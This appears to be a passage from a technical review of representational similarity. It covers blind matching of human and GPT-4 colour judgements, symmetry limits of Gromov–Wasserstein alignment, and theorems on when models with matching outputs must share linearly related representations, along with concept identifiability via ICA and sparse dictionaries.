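An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared the same human ratings with those of language models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers gave each model pairs of hex codes, the six-digit codes that specify colours on a screen, and asked it to rate the difference from 0 to 7, averaging five answers for each pair. For comparison, they computed distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and CIELAB. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and the distance formula they used for CIELAB approximates how different two colours look.

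| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of the tables | Colours matched blindly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

CIELAB correlates more strongly with human judgements than GPT-3.5 does but performs worse in the blind test. GPT-4 therefore wasn't simply converting the codes into one of these colour spaces and measuring the distance. When the researchers showed coloured patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was only slightly lower.

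The human table in this study averaged the ratings of all 426 participants, so it contained less noise than the tables from groups of 128. The 91.4% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 resembled people more closely than people resemble one another. Kawakita and colleagues also compared only GPT-4's answers. They had no access to its activations and left open whether the model arranged colours the same way internally.

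Later studies have looked inside models, and which network looks most human depends on which human data researchers use. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) describes a study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi blindly matched sixteen networks with human colour judgements. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, seemed to come closest to the fine structure of those judgements. Igali and Shamoi kept the colour labels attached and compared eleven image models with a map of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 participants. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, matched this map best, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 for the two CLIP models.

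*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) used a finer test and found a larger gap between models and people. It measured how much a colour has to change before a model or a person can tell the difference. The best model's thresholds had an overlap score of only about 0.22 with human thresholds, where 1 is complete overlap, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

### From matching judgements to matching experiences

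GPT-4's success casts doubt on the claim that a blind match proves two people have the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen points out that language models can produce colour similarities that match people's, but that this doesn't mean the models consciously experience colour. Allen also argues that two people could see every colour differently even if their experiences had the same structure.

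This is the case of unfamiliar colours in a familiar pattern, and no comparison of distances can detect it. Allen argues against the hypothesis that people whose colour experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. That is a fair objection to some press coverage of the 2025 study, but the study itself makes a weaker claim. Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but explicitly not sufficient. They also say that a match does not lead them to consider language models conscious.

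There is also a gap between judgements and experiences. The colour scientists Bosten and Franklin raised it in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025), a response to a different study that compared colour similarity ratings from children and adults. They argue that such ratings cannot isolate processes specific to colour experience, because models of basic colour signals already account for the ratings well. A difference between two people's ratings might arise in the eye, in the pathways from the eye to the brain, or in the cortex. Kawakita and colleagues likewise accept that the ratings they collected may partly reflect what people know about colours. Their experiment therefore gives good evidence that groups of people with typical vision share a structure of colour judgements, but weaker evidence that they share a structure of experience.

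### Why more data cannot break a tie

Whether blind matching can work also depends on which colours the experimenter chooses. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, make this precise with a short theorem. Let σ be an automorphism of the first table, so that A(σ(i), σ(j)) = A(i, j) for every pair of colours. Then applying σ before any relabelling π leaves the cost unchanged:

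L(π∘σ) = L(π)

The proof takes three steps. By definition, the left side is

Σ [A(i, j) − B(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j)))]²

Because σ is an automorphism, we can replace A(i, j) with A(σ(i), σ(j)):

Σ [A(σ(i), σ(j)) − B(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j)))]²

Now write k for σ(i) and l for σ(j). Since σ only reorders the colours, k and l still run through all of them exactly once, and the sum becomes

Σ [A(k, l) − B(π(k), π(l))]²

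which is L(π).

The theorem holds for every relabelling, including the correct one. So if the table has eight automorphisms, as the square does, the correct matching ties with seven others, whatever numbers the second table contains. A better search program can't break the tie, because all eight matchings score exactly the same.

More ratings of the same colours make the table more accurate, but they don't remove the symmetry of the arrangement. In a real experiment, some noise will remain and break the exact tie, but then the noise determines which matching fits best. Adding more evenly spaced colours to a circle increases the number of tied matchings, because nine such colours have 18 automorphisms (nine rotations and nine reflections), while 72 have 144.

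Other researchers had already noticed such ties and suggested breaking them with extra information about each item. Xu and Kanan reply that this fails for equally spaced stimuli if the extra information rotates with the circle. They propose instead to avoid the tie by choosing different stimuli before the experiment begins.

### Nine evenly spaced hues

Their main example is a set of nine colours from a published brain-imaging study. The colours are fully vivid hues, evenly spaced in HSV (hue, saturation, value), a system many computer colour pickers use. HSV arranges colours in a cylinder, with hue as the angle. If people's colour space had that shape, moving each hue one place around the circle would leave every distance between the colours the same.

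Xu and Kanan varied the number of random starts from 5 to 320 to test whether more searching would help. They used human judgements and two sets of artificial data, one with the symmetry of the ring and one from nine irregularly placed points.

| Data | With 5 starts | With 320 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial ring of nine | Average error 0.638 | Average error 0.623 |
| Nine irregular points | Recovered | Recovered |
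| Human judgements of the nine hues | All nine right in 62% of runs | All nine right in 100% of runs |
| Human judgements of the 93 colours | Average error 0.155 | Average error 0.052 |

The average error measures how far the chosen colour lies from the right one. On the ring, it stayed close to the error expected from picking at random among the 18 tied matchings. In a further 300 repetitions, every solution for the ring was one of its rotations or reflections and fit the similarities exactly. The search was working properly, but the data gave it no basis for choosing among these solutions.

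Human judgements of the same nine hues led to the right answer because people perceive the hues as less evenly spaced than they are in HSV. Turning the ring by one or more places changes the HSV distances by at most 0.3% of the table's overall size, but changes the distances in human judgements by 26%. Without this unevenness, the choice of stimuli could have made matching impossible. The experimenters could not have known this in advance, since the shape of human colour space was part of what they wanted to find out.

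Vision models may be closer to the symmetrical case. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, showed the nine colours to more than 30 vision models and found that many of their distance tables had the mirror symmetry of the HSV circle. Tables from human brain scans lacked it. The contrast is uncertain because Xu judged the pattern by eye, and noise in the brain scans could hide a symmetry. Xu and Kanan later measured how well people's brain data agreed with one another in one colour-sensitive area and found an upper limit of about 0.22, compared with 0.89 for their spoken or typed judgements.

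### How wrong a cheap answer can be

Xu and Kanan found that one way to check a set of colours in advance favours the wrong set. The check looks for the wrong relabelling with the smallest mismatch in similarities, and a larger value is meant to be better. Under CIELAB, this value is 0.0794 for the nine hues but only 0.0025 for the 93 colours, although the 93 are the ones that can be matched blind. A large set always contains some nearly identical colours, and swapping two of them adds almost no mismatch and does little harm. No run with the 93 colours got every colour right, because at least one such pair was always swapped.

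They therefore define the *catastrophic cost* as the lowest cost of any relabelling that gets at least half the colours badly wrong. A colour counts as badly wrong if it moves by more than a quarter of the greatest distance in the set. The nine hues score exactly 0 and the 93 colours score 0.33. Each score is the worst case over several candidate colour spaces, since the experimenter doesn't yet know which one is right. The zero comes from HSV, and leaving HSV out raises the nine hues' score only to 0.040.

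Other evenly spaced stimuli common in research also score zero under the standard models of how people perceive them. Examples are twelve orientations of a striped pattern, twelve directions of motion and twelve tones within an octave. A single symmetry is enough to give a score of zero if it moves many items a long way. Xu and Kanan give the example of the corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Swapping every corner with the opposite one leaves all distances unchanged.

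A score of zero proves that the stimuli can't determine the matching under that model of perception. A positive score is weaker evidence, because a large set has too many relabellings to check them all, and the search may have missed one with a lower score.

### Changing only the colours

In the most direct test of this measure, Xu and Kanan took 93 representations from various layers of twelve vision models. They split the neurons of each representation into two halves and blindly matched the colours between them. Both halves came from the same layer and had responded to the same images, so the right answer was known and there was little measurement noise.

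They then changed only which nine colours the models saw. One set was the published ring. The second had the highest catastrophic cost they could find, and they chose it using only the candidate colour spaces, before looking at any model. The third was drawn at random from the whole range of colours.

| Nine colours shown | Representations with at least half the colours badly wrong |
|---|---|
| Published ring | 75.3% |
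| Random draw | 15.1% |
| Set with high catastrophic cost | 2.2% |

The share of representations with all nine colours matched correctly rose from 8.6% with the ring to 52.7% with the chosen set. The change turned a catastrophic matching into a usable one for 68 representations and did the reverse for none. The result for random colours shows that most of the gain came from no longer using the ring, but choosing the colours carefully removed most of the remaining failures.

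None of the 93 representations had the ring's exact symmetry, yet three quarters of them failed on the ring. A near-symmetry can therefore make blind matching fail, because small differences between the two halves outweigh the small difference in how well right and wrong matches fit. The test was also easier than matching two separately trained models, whose representations differ more than two halves of one layer do, so the 2.2% failure rate may not carry over.

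The ring also made the models look more different than they were. The typical disagreement between two representations' distance tables (one minus their rank correlation) was 0.555 on the ring and 0.101 on the chosen set. Since two halves of the same representation often failed to match on the ring, much of the apparent difference between models probably came from instability within each model.

In a similar experiment with striped patterns, 51.6% of the representations had a catastrophic matching when the twelve orientations were evenly spaced. Clearly uneven spacing reduced this to 19.4%, but small random shifts brought no reliable improvement. For colours, Xu and Kanan recommend varying saturation and value as well as hue. In their simulations, about 18 to 24 colours were enough to get most of the benefit.

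### Photographs and sentences

Experimenters deliberately choose evenly spaced hues, but ordinary photographs and sentences aren't arranged in a circle. Xu and Kanan calculated a catastrophic cost of 0.224 for 200 everyday objects, using distances based on human similarity judgements. That is far from zero, but the random colours had a similar score of 0.175 and still failed for 15.1% of representations.

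Ordinary inputs could cause a related problem for features. Suppose that snow and mountains always appear together in a collection of photographs. A feature for snow and a feature for mountains would then respond to exactly the same photographs, and nobody could tell from the responses which feature in one model corresponds to which in another. Adding a few photographs of snowy streets would help distinguish the features, while adding more of snowy mountains would not. The arbitrary order of a network's neurons is a different kind of ambiguity, because it remains whatever inputs researchers use.

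Xu and Kanan have not tested this idea, and they do not claim that comparisons between models are generally at risk. They leave open whether near-symmetries in collections of natural images or text are common enough to matter in practice. The answer matters for attempts to match text and image embeddings blindly, which rely on such inputs.

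## If two models behave alike, must their representations match?

Researchers can usually run two neural networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs as well as their activations. If the outputs agree exactly on every input, then for a large class of models and under a mild condition, the activations just before the output provably differ only by an invertible linear map. If the outputs agree only approximately, whether the representations must match depends on how we measure the disagreement.

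### From an activation to a probability

A language model chooses among *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. It turns the text so far, x, into a final-layer activation f(x), which this literature calls the *embedding* of x. It also stores a list of numbers of the same length for each token y, called the *unembedding* g(y). The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. This sum is the token's *logit*, or score. The *softmax* function turns all the logits into probabilities:

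p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)), where the sum runs over every token z.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that this form covers GPT-2, GPT-3, many image classifiers and several methods for learning from unlabelled data. The function f can be a network of any depth and design, so the two models don't need the same architecture.

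Suppose two image classifiers each have a two-number embedding and three possible outputs. For one photograph, Model 1's embedding is (3, 1) and Model 2's is (4, 1).

| Output | Unembedding in Model 1 | Unembedding in Model 2 | Logit in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 5 | 26.8% |
| Dog | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | 6 | 73.0% |
| Car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2% |

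Given Model 2's unembeddings and output probabilities, only one embedding (a, b) is possible for this photograph. The natural logarithm of the cat probability divided by the car probability is 5, so a + b = 5. The same calculation for dog and car gives 2a − 2b = 6. The only solution to both equations is (4, 1).

### Enough different outputs

Solving for two unknown numbers requires two independent equations, and solving for an embedding with M numbers requires M. The *diversity condition* ensures that there are enough equations. It requires that the differences between unembeddings span the whole M-dimensional space, and that the embeddings do too. A set of vectors spans a space if weighted sums of them can reach every point in it.

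M independent differences require at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while the embeddings in its smallest version have 768 dimensions, so it has far more outputs than it needs. A large vocabulary doesn't quite guarantee enough independent differences, because they could all still lie in a single plane. Roeder and colleagues consider this a minor worry for neural networks, since randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of producing such an arrangement. A classifier with ten classes and 500 neurons in its last hidden layer can't meet the condition, because ten outputs give at most nine independent differences.

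### The proof

Let f and g be the embeddings and unembeddings of one model, and f′ and g′ those of another. Suppose both embeddings have M dimensions, the first model meets the diversity condition, and, for any given input, each output has the same probability under both models.

We choose one output y₀ as a reference and compare another output yᵢ with it. When we divide the two probabilities, the sums in their denominators cancel. Taking logarithms leaves only a dot product, which must be the same in both models:

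f(x)·[g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)]

This is one equation about the input x. Diversity lets us choose M outputs whose differences from y₀ are independent in the first model. We write these differences as the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same outputs as the columns of L′. The M equations then become one:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse, and so does its transpose Lᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

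f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

The matrix A contains only unembeddings. It doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map works for every input.

We still have to show that A is invertible. If it weren't, all the first model's embeddings would lie in a smaller subspace, which the second part of the diversity condition rules out.

The unembeddings must change in the opposite way to keep the dot products the same. Because the embeddings span the space, substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the first equation shows that each difference g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹ times the corresponding difference in the second model. Conversely, applying any invertible A in this way leaves every probability unchanged. The representation is therefore identifiable from the outputs only up to an invertible linear map.

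This means every linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other. If a probe has weights w in the first model, the weights Aᵀw give the same score in the second model for every input. Distances and angles may differ between the models, because an invertible linear map need not preserve them. The theorem also doesn't distinguish directions that are concepts from directions that are mixtures, since doing so requires further assumptions about the data.

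### When the outputs miss part of the space

Suppose Model 1 lacked diversity because its unembedding for dog was (2, 4), twice the one for cat. Every probability would then depend only on the first number in the embedding plus twice the second. The embeddings (3, 1) and (5, 0) would give identical outputs, and a second model could store anything in the direction that doesn't affect the outputs.

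*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows what remains of the theorem in such cases. It projects the embeddings and unembeddings onto the parts that affect the dot product. If two models have the same outputs, these parts have the same number of dimensions in both models and are related by an invertible linear map, though the full embeddings can differ in dimension. For example, if a model has three-dimensional embeddings but its unembeddings all lie in a plane, it can be equivalent to a model that uses only two dimensions.

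In many language models, the arrow from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the arrow from "lucky" to "luckiest". If part of this pattern lies in directions that don't affect the output, an equivalent model can distort it. Marconato and colleagues therefore define linear properties through the output. In one example, they add the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text. The property holds if a flat boundary separates the embeddings of texts for which "yes" is the most likely next token from those for which "no" is. They proved that, under suitable conditions, such properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none.

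### Where the theorem came from

Roeder and colleagues adapted their proof from work on nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering latent variables from measurements that mix them. Hyvärinen and colleagues had shown in 2018 that certain models recover the true latent variables up to an affine map. At about the same time as Roeder, Khemakhem and colleagues proved a result similar to Roeder's for a different family of models.

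The 2020 theorem relates one learned representation to another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from the usual aim of identifiability theory, which is to relate a learned representation to the latent variables that produced the data. Two models' representations could therefore match perfectly even if neither model had recovered those variables.

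Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real training comes to the ideal case. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations rise and fall together. The average correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear map of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. In a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions, with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the average correlation rose to its maximum during training. For networks trained on pieces of small photographs, the average increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

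They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Across models, the last layers were more linearly related than the three earlier layers examined. This fits the theory but doesn't test it strictly, because the four models have embeddings of different sizes and give different outputs.

### Biases and affine maps

Many models add a fixed number, a *bias*, to each logit. In these models, we can also shift every embedding by the same vector and adjust the biases so that the outputs stay the same. For example, if we add (1, 0) to all of Model 2's embeddings, (4, 1) becomes (5, 1), and the logits for cat and dog rise by 1 and 2. Subtracting 1 from cat's bias and 2 from dog's restores the old logits.

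Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extended the theorem to models with output biases by appending the constant 1 to every embedding and each output's bias to its unembedding. The logit is then an ordinary dot product with one more dimension, so the linear theorem applies. Because the last coordinate is always 1 in both models, the linear map in the larger space acts as an affine map on the original embeddings. Under the corresponding diversity conditions, models with biases and identical outputs therefore have final-layer activations related by an invertible affine map.

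This result also limits which probes have a counterpart in every equivalent model. Lee and Kondor studied families of continuous probes that have a limited number of adjustable weights and stay the same family after any affine change of coordinates. They proved that the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. A linear probe has degree 1, and a degree-2 probe can also multiply the activations of pairs of neurons, which lets it detect some properties that linear probes miss. In one test, they hid two values of +1 or −1 in 64-dimensional activations and used probes to tell whether the values were equal. Linear probes scored 50%, which is chance, and degree-2 probes scored 100%.

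A probe restricted to a few selected products of neuron activations doesn't belong to such a family. In another test, Lee and Kondor kept the 50 most useful products, changed the coordinates, and let the probe use only the products at the same 50 positions. Its predictions became much worse than always guessing the average, although the activations still contained the same information.

### What a set of probes can see

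A researcher who wants to compare particular concepts may not need the whole activation. Suppose Model 1 has three neurons and we have two probes for it. The fur probe reads the first neuron, the whisker probe reads the second, and neither responds to the third. Each probe then gives the same output for the activations (3, 1, 7) and (3, 1, −2).

Lee and Kondor treat two activations as the same point when they differ only in directions that no probe in the set can detect. They call the resulting space the *probe-visible quotient*. Here it has two dimensions, and the photograph is at the point with fur 3 and whiskers 1. Suppose Model 2 has only two neurons, its fur probe subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's, and its whisker probe reads the second neuron's value. If the photograph's activation in Model 2 is (4, 1), it also has fur 4 − 1 = 3 and whiskers 1.

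The theorem applies when the two sets of probes realise the same family of linear concepts, meaning that weighted sums of one model's probes can produce exactly the same patterns of scores across the inputs as weighted sums of the other's. Distinct probes must also give different scores on at least one input. The probe-visible quotients of the two models are then *canonically* the same space, meaning that they can be matched without choosing axes. A point in this space assigns a score to every concept in the family, and each input gets the same scores in both models.

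This theorem makes the strong assumption that both models realise the same concepts. In return, it doesn't require equal outputs or equal dimensions, and it isn't limited to the final layer. Experiments such as those in which Lee and Kondor moved safety probes between language models can test whether two trained models satisfy the assumption. Even when they do, the match covers only what the chosen probes read.

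### Only the last layer, and only exact agreement

The theorems that start from equal outputs require the models to agree, on every input they are compared on, about every token, including tokens that would make no sense as the next word. Independently trained models almost never do. The standard version also requires embeddings of the same dimension, although Marconato and colleagues removed this requirement for the directions that affect the output.

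The proof relies on a single linear step that turns the final layer's activation into logits. Nonlinear steps follow the earlier layers, and two networks could reach the same final embedding through quite different intermediate activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Similar middle layers in two language models would therefore be an empirical finding that these theorems don't explain.

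### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated embeddings

The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)], averaged over the inputs x.

The KL divergence between two models is zero only if they give the same probabilities. Training a model to predict data reduces the KL divergence between the data's probabilities and the model's.

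KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so disagreements about unlikely outputs barely affect it. Suppose Model 1 classifies a photograph and gives "truck" a probability of 99.9%, "car" 0.0999% and "frog" 0.0001%. Model 2 swaps the probabilities of car and frog. The KL divergence is only about 0.007, but the log-ratio of car to frog is 6.9 in Model 1 and −6.9 in Model 2. If we double every logit, both models give "truck" an even higher probability. The KL divergence falls to about 0.00001, while the log-ratios grow to 13.8 and −13.8. The identifiability proof relies on these log-ratios, so its equations can be far from holding even when the KL divergence is tiny.

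Nielsen and colleagues proved that, for any KL divergence above zero, however small, they can construct two models that are at least that close but whose embeddings are not related by any invertible linear map.

In two dimensions, the construction resembles a clock face with one hand for each label. The hands are the unembeddings, all of the same length, and the embeddings of each label's inputs cluster around that label's hand. To make the second model, we reorder some of the labels around the clock and turn each cluster with its hand. Every embedding keeps its length and its angle to its own label's hand.

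We then lengthen all the hands in both models and leave the embeddings where they are. Each embedding points closer to its own label's hand than to any other, so the gap between that label's logit and the others grows, and the label's probability approaches 1. This happens for the same labels in both models, so the KL divergence approaches zero.

A linear map can't undo the reordering because it keeps nearby points close together. Near the border between two neighbouring clusters, some inputs have almost identical embeddings in the first model. If the second model moves the two clusters apart, those inputs end up far from each other. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the hands from 3 to 18 in a numerical example, the KL divergence dropped from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

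The same construction shows that low training error doesn't guarantee matching representations either. When each input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates. This applies less directly to ordinary text, where many sentences have several reasonable next words. But most of the vocabulary is usually very unlikely at each point, so two models can disagree substantially about those unlikely words with little effect on the KL divergence between them.

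### Ten classifiers with different neighbours

A constructed example doesn't show that training produces such models. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers had the same design but different random starting weights. Their embeddings had two dimensions so that the researchers could plot them.

The photographs in each category formed a cluster. In all ten models, cars were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs, but other neighbours varied. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five models, while in four others frogs came between them. Trucks were between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in another. These two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

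The researchers suggest that some categories look so similar that separating them would harm performance, while others can go in several equally good places. This would explain why the data determine only part of the arrangement.

The experiment supports the claim that equally good classifiers can have different representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, larger than in any of the constructed pairs. The two-dimensional embeddings also force the ten clusters into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. Most classifiers have much larger embeddings, in which each cluster can have more neighbours, so this kind of disagreement may be less common.

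### Measuring disagreement in logits

A different measure of closeness can restore the link between outputs and representations. Lee and Kondor proved a version of their theorem for models whose logits are close but not equal. If the average squared difference between the two models' logits is at most ε², some linear map from one model's activations to the other's has an average squared error of at most

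ε² / σ².

The number σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's *readout*, the matrix that turns activations into logits. It is the smallest factor by which that matrix stretches any direction. If a readout multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, an error of 5 along the second direction changes the logits by 0.05, so logits can be very close even when activations differ substantially along that direction. A readout with such a small σ is badly *conditioned*. If σ is zero, changes along some direction have no effect on the logits, and the unembeddings do not span the space.

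This theorem is compatible with the clock-face construction because its bound depends on the difference between logits, not on KL divergence. Lengthening the hands increases the logit difference ε and σ by the same factor, so the ratio ε/σ and the bound stay the same even as the KL divergence goes to zero. Good conditioning makes the bound informative only when the logits are also close.

Nielsen and colleagues had already proposed another measure in 2025, the *log-likelihood variance distance*. It rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much their differences vary across inputs and across outputs. In the clock-face example, it stayed at about 1.32 however small the KL divergence became. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, by one measure, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding's dimension.

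Because that dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). This limit is 0.25 for two dimensions, but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem puts no useful limit on their dissimilarity.

A year later, much of the same team defined a distance between two models' logits in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026). They centre each model's logits to sum to zero for every input, then take the root of the average squared difference between the models. A small distance guarantees a high average canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough along every dimension of the embedding. Like Lee and Kondor's bound, this one is weak when some direction hardly affects the logits.

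They also found when KL divergence is enough. If neither model ever gives any output a probability below some fixed number τ, which must be less than 1/3, then

(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ × KL.

This excludes the clock-face construction, where the probabilities of wrong labels shrink towards zero. But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Real language models give many tokens probabilities far lower than 1/50,000, which makes the factor even larger. The inequality therefore guarantees something useful only if the KL divergence is extremely small.

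The choice of measure matters for *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared the standard method, which minimises KL divergence, with training the student to match the teacher's logits, using artificial data and two sets of images. Matching logits brought the students' representations closer to the teacher's. On images with labelled attributes, a linear method could separate the attributes in the student trained to match logits, but not in the one trained to minimise KL divergence. Developers therefore have a reason to match logits if they want a teacher's probes to have counterparts in the student.

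### Why wider networks agree more

Since ordinary training reduces KL divergence, these theorems don't explain why separately trained models often have similar representations. Network size seems to be part of the reason. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They varied the width of the hidden layers from 16 to 256 neurons, trained 20 networks for each setting, and kept only those with accuracy above 90%.

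The wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance, and more similar embeddings. Both measures also varied less across pairs of wider networks. This agrees with Roeder's earlier finding that linear similarity increases with the number of hidden units. In the 2025 experiment, the extra neurons changed how the networks computed their embeddings but not the number of embedding dimensions, which was two at every width.

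The theory doesn't require this trend. A very wide network could still place its clusters in an unusual order and get an excellent loss. More likely, training leads wide networks towards similar solutions among the many that would work, but the experiment measured only the outcome, not what in the training causes it.

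## When does the data fix individual concepts, and not only the space they span?

If two models' activations match up to an invertible linear map, the models contain the same linear concepts, but the match doesn't determine which directions correspond to those concepts. A direction for fur, one for whiskers and one halfway between them all fit the outputs equally well. To pick out individual concepts, we also have to look at how they vary across inputs.

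### A round cloud and a square one

Suppose an object's size and brightness vary independently across a collection of pictures. We plot each picture as a point, with size x on one axis and brightness y on the other, each measured from its average and scaled so that both have the same spread.

If both variables follow a bell curve, or *Gaussian* distribution, the density of points at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). This density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. Someone who sees only the points could draw the axes at any angle, and the coordinates along them would still be independent and Gaussian.

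If both variables are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which are uncorrelated but not independent. When the first reaches its maximum of √2, x and y must both be 1, so the second must be 0. Only axes parallel to the sides of the square give independent coordinates. The asymmetry created by the corners rules out most rotations, just as the lightness of yellow rules out the half-turn of the hue circle. We still don't know which axis is size, or which end of each axis is the high end, so eight arrangements remain.

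### Linear and nonlinear mixing

A network rarely represents size and brightness in separate neurons. If each neuron holds a weighted sum of the two, the cloud of activations is a stretched and slanted version of the cloud of size and brightness values. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is meant to undo this by finding directions along which the values are independent.

We can easily transform the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If two sets of latent variables both have these properties, any linear map T between them must satisfy TTᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. T is therefore a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so only the directions of the axes remain unknown.

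Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence determines the rotation, up to the order and signs of the axes, if at most one of the latent variables is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive this from an older theorem by Darmois. He showed that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that does more than reorder axes or flip signs produces sums in which at least two of the variables each appear more than once. If those sums were independent, both variables would have to be Gaussian, which Comon's condition excludes.

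Nonlinear mixing is much harder to undo. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone cannot identify the latent variables when the mixing is nonlinear. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) illustrates why with a mixing function that rotates each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Every point stays at the same distance from the centre, so a round Gaussian cloud keeps exactly the same distribution, but a straight line through the centre becomes a spiral. The two new coordinates are still independent and Gaussian, but each now depends on both size and brightness.

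The same problem occurs with non-Gaussian variables. We can stretch the two axes of the square separately until its points form a round Gaussian cloud, apply the spiral, and then reverse the stretching. The points fill the square evenly again and their coordinates are independent, but those coordinates are no longer size and brightness.

Researchers have since found several kinds of side information that restore identifiability. Klindt and colleagues list, among others, the order of observations in time, labels, and interventions that change some latent variables. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) adds to a general dataset others filtered for particular concepts, such as one with mostly pictures of dark red objects. Under mild conditions, n + 2 datasets are enough to identify n concepts, each up to its unit and zero point, even if the mixing is nonlinear.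 Most earlier guarantees needed about as many datasets as the latent space has dimensions. This method needs fewer because it doesn't try to recover anything outside the chosen concepts. However, it cannot discover new concepts, because somebody has to choose the concepts and filter the data for them.

### Concepts that are usually absent

Sparse concepts can be identified without labels. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, but each input contains only one of them. The activations then lie on three lines through the origin, one for each concept. These lines are visible in a plot of the activations, and rotating the axes doesn't move them. Only the order of the concepts and the unit along each line remain arbitrary.

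Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea when they rewrite activations as combinations of a few dictionary entries. Squires and Ravikumar give conditions under which such a dictionary is unique up to order and scale. Each activation must be an exact weighted sum of at most s concept directions. Every combination of up to s concepts must occur in the data. Finally, any 2s directions must be linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

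The number 2s comes from comparing two different combinations of s concepts. If both produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero. Independence rules that out, so each activation has only one such combination in a given dictionary.

We also need to rule out a rival dictionary that describes the data just as sparsely. Suppose there are three concepts, fur, whiskers and tail, and at most two are present at once. Their values fill three planes, one for each pair of concepts. Any map from this description to an equally sparse one must take these planes to the planes of the new description. The fur axis is where the fur-whiskers and fur-tail planes meet, so it must land where two of the new planes meet, which is the axis of a single new concept. This argument fails if some combinations never occur. For example,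 if snow and mountains always appear together, the data contain none of the planes that would separate them.

Both this theorem and Comon's follow from a more general result in the same paper. A redescription of the concepts can remain ambiguous only if it is consistent with our assumptions about both how concepts are distributed and how they produce activations. For ICA, assuming linear mixing leaves all invertible linear maps. Assuming independence and equal variances reduces these to rotations, and excluding Gaussian variables then leaves only reorderings and sign flips.

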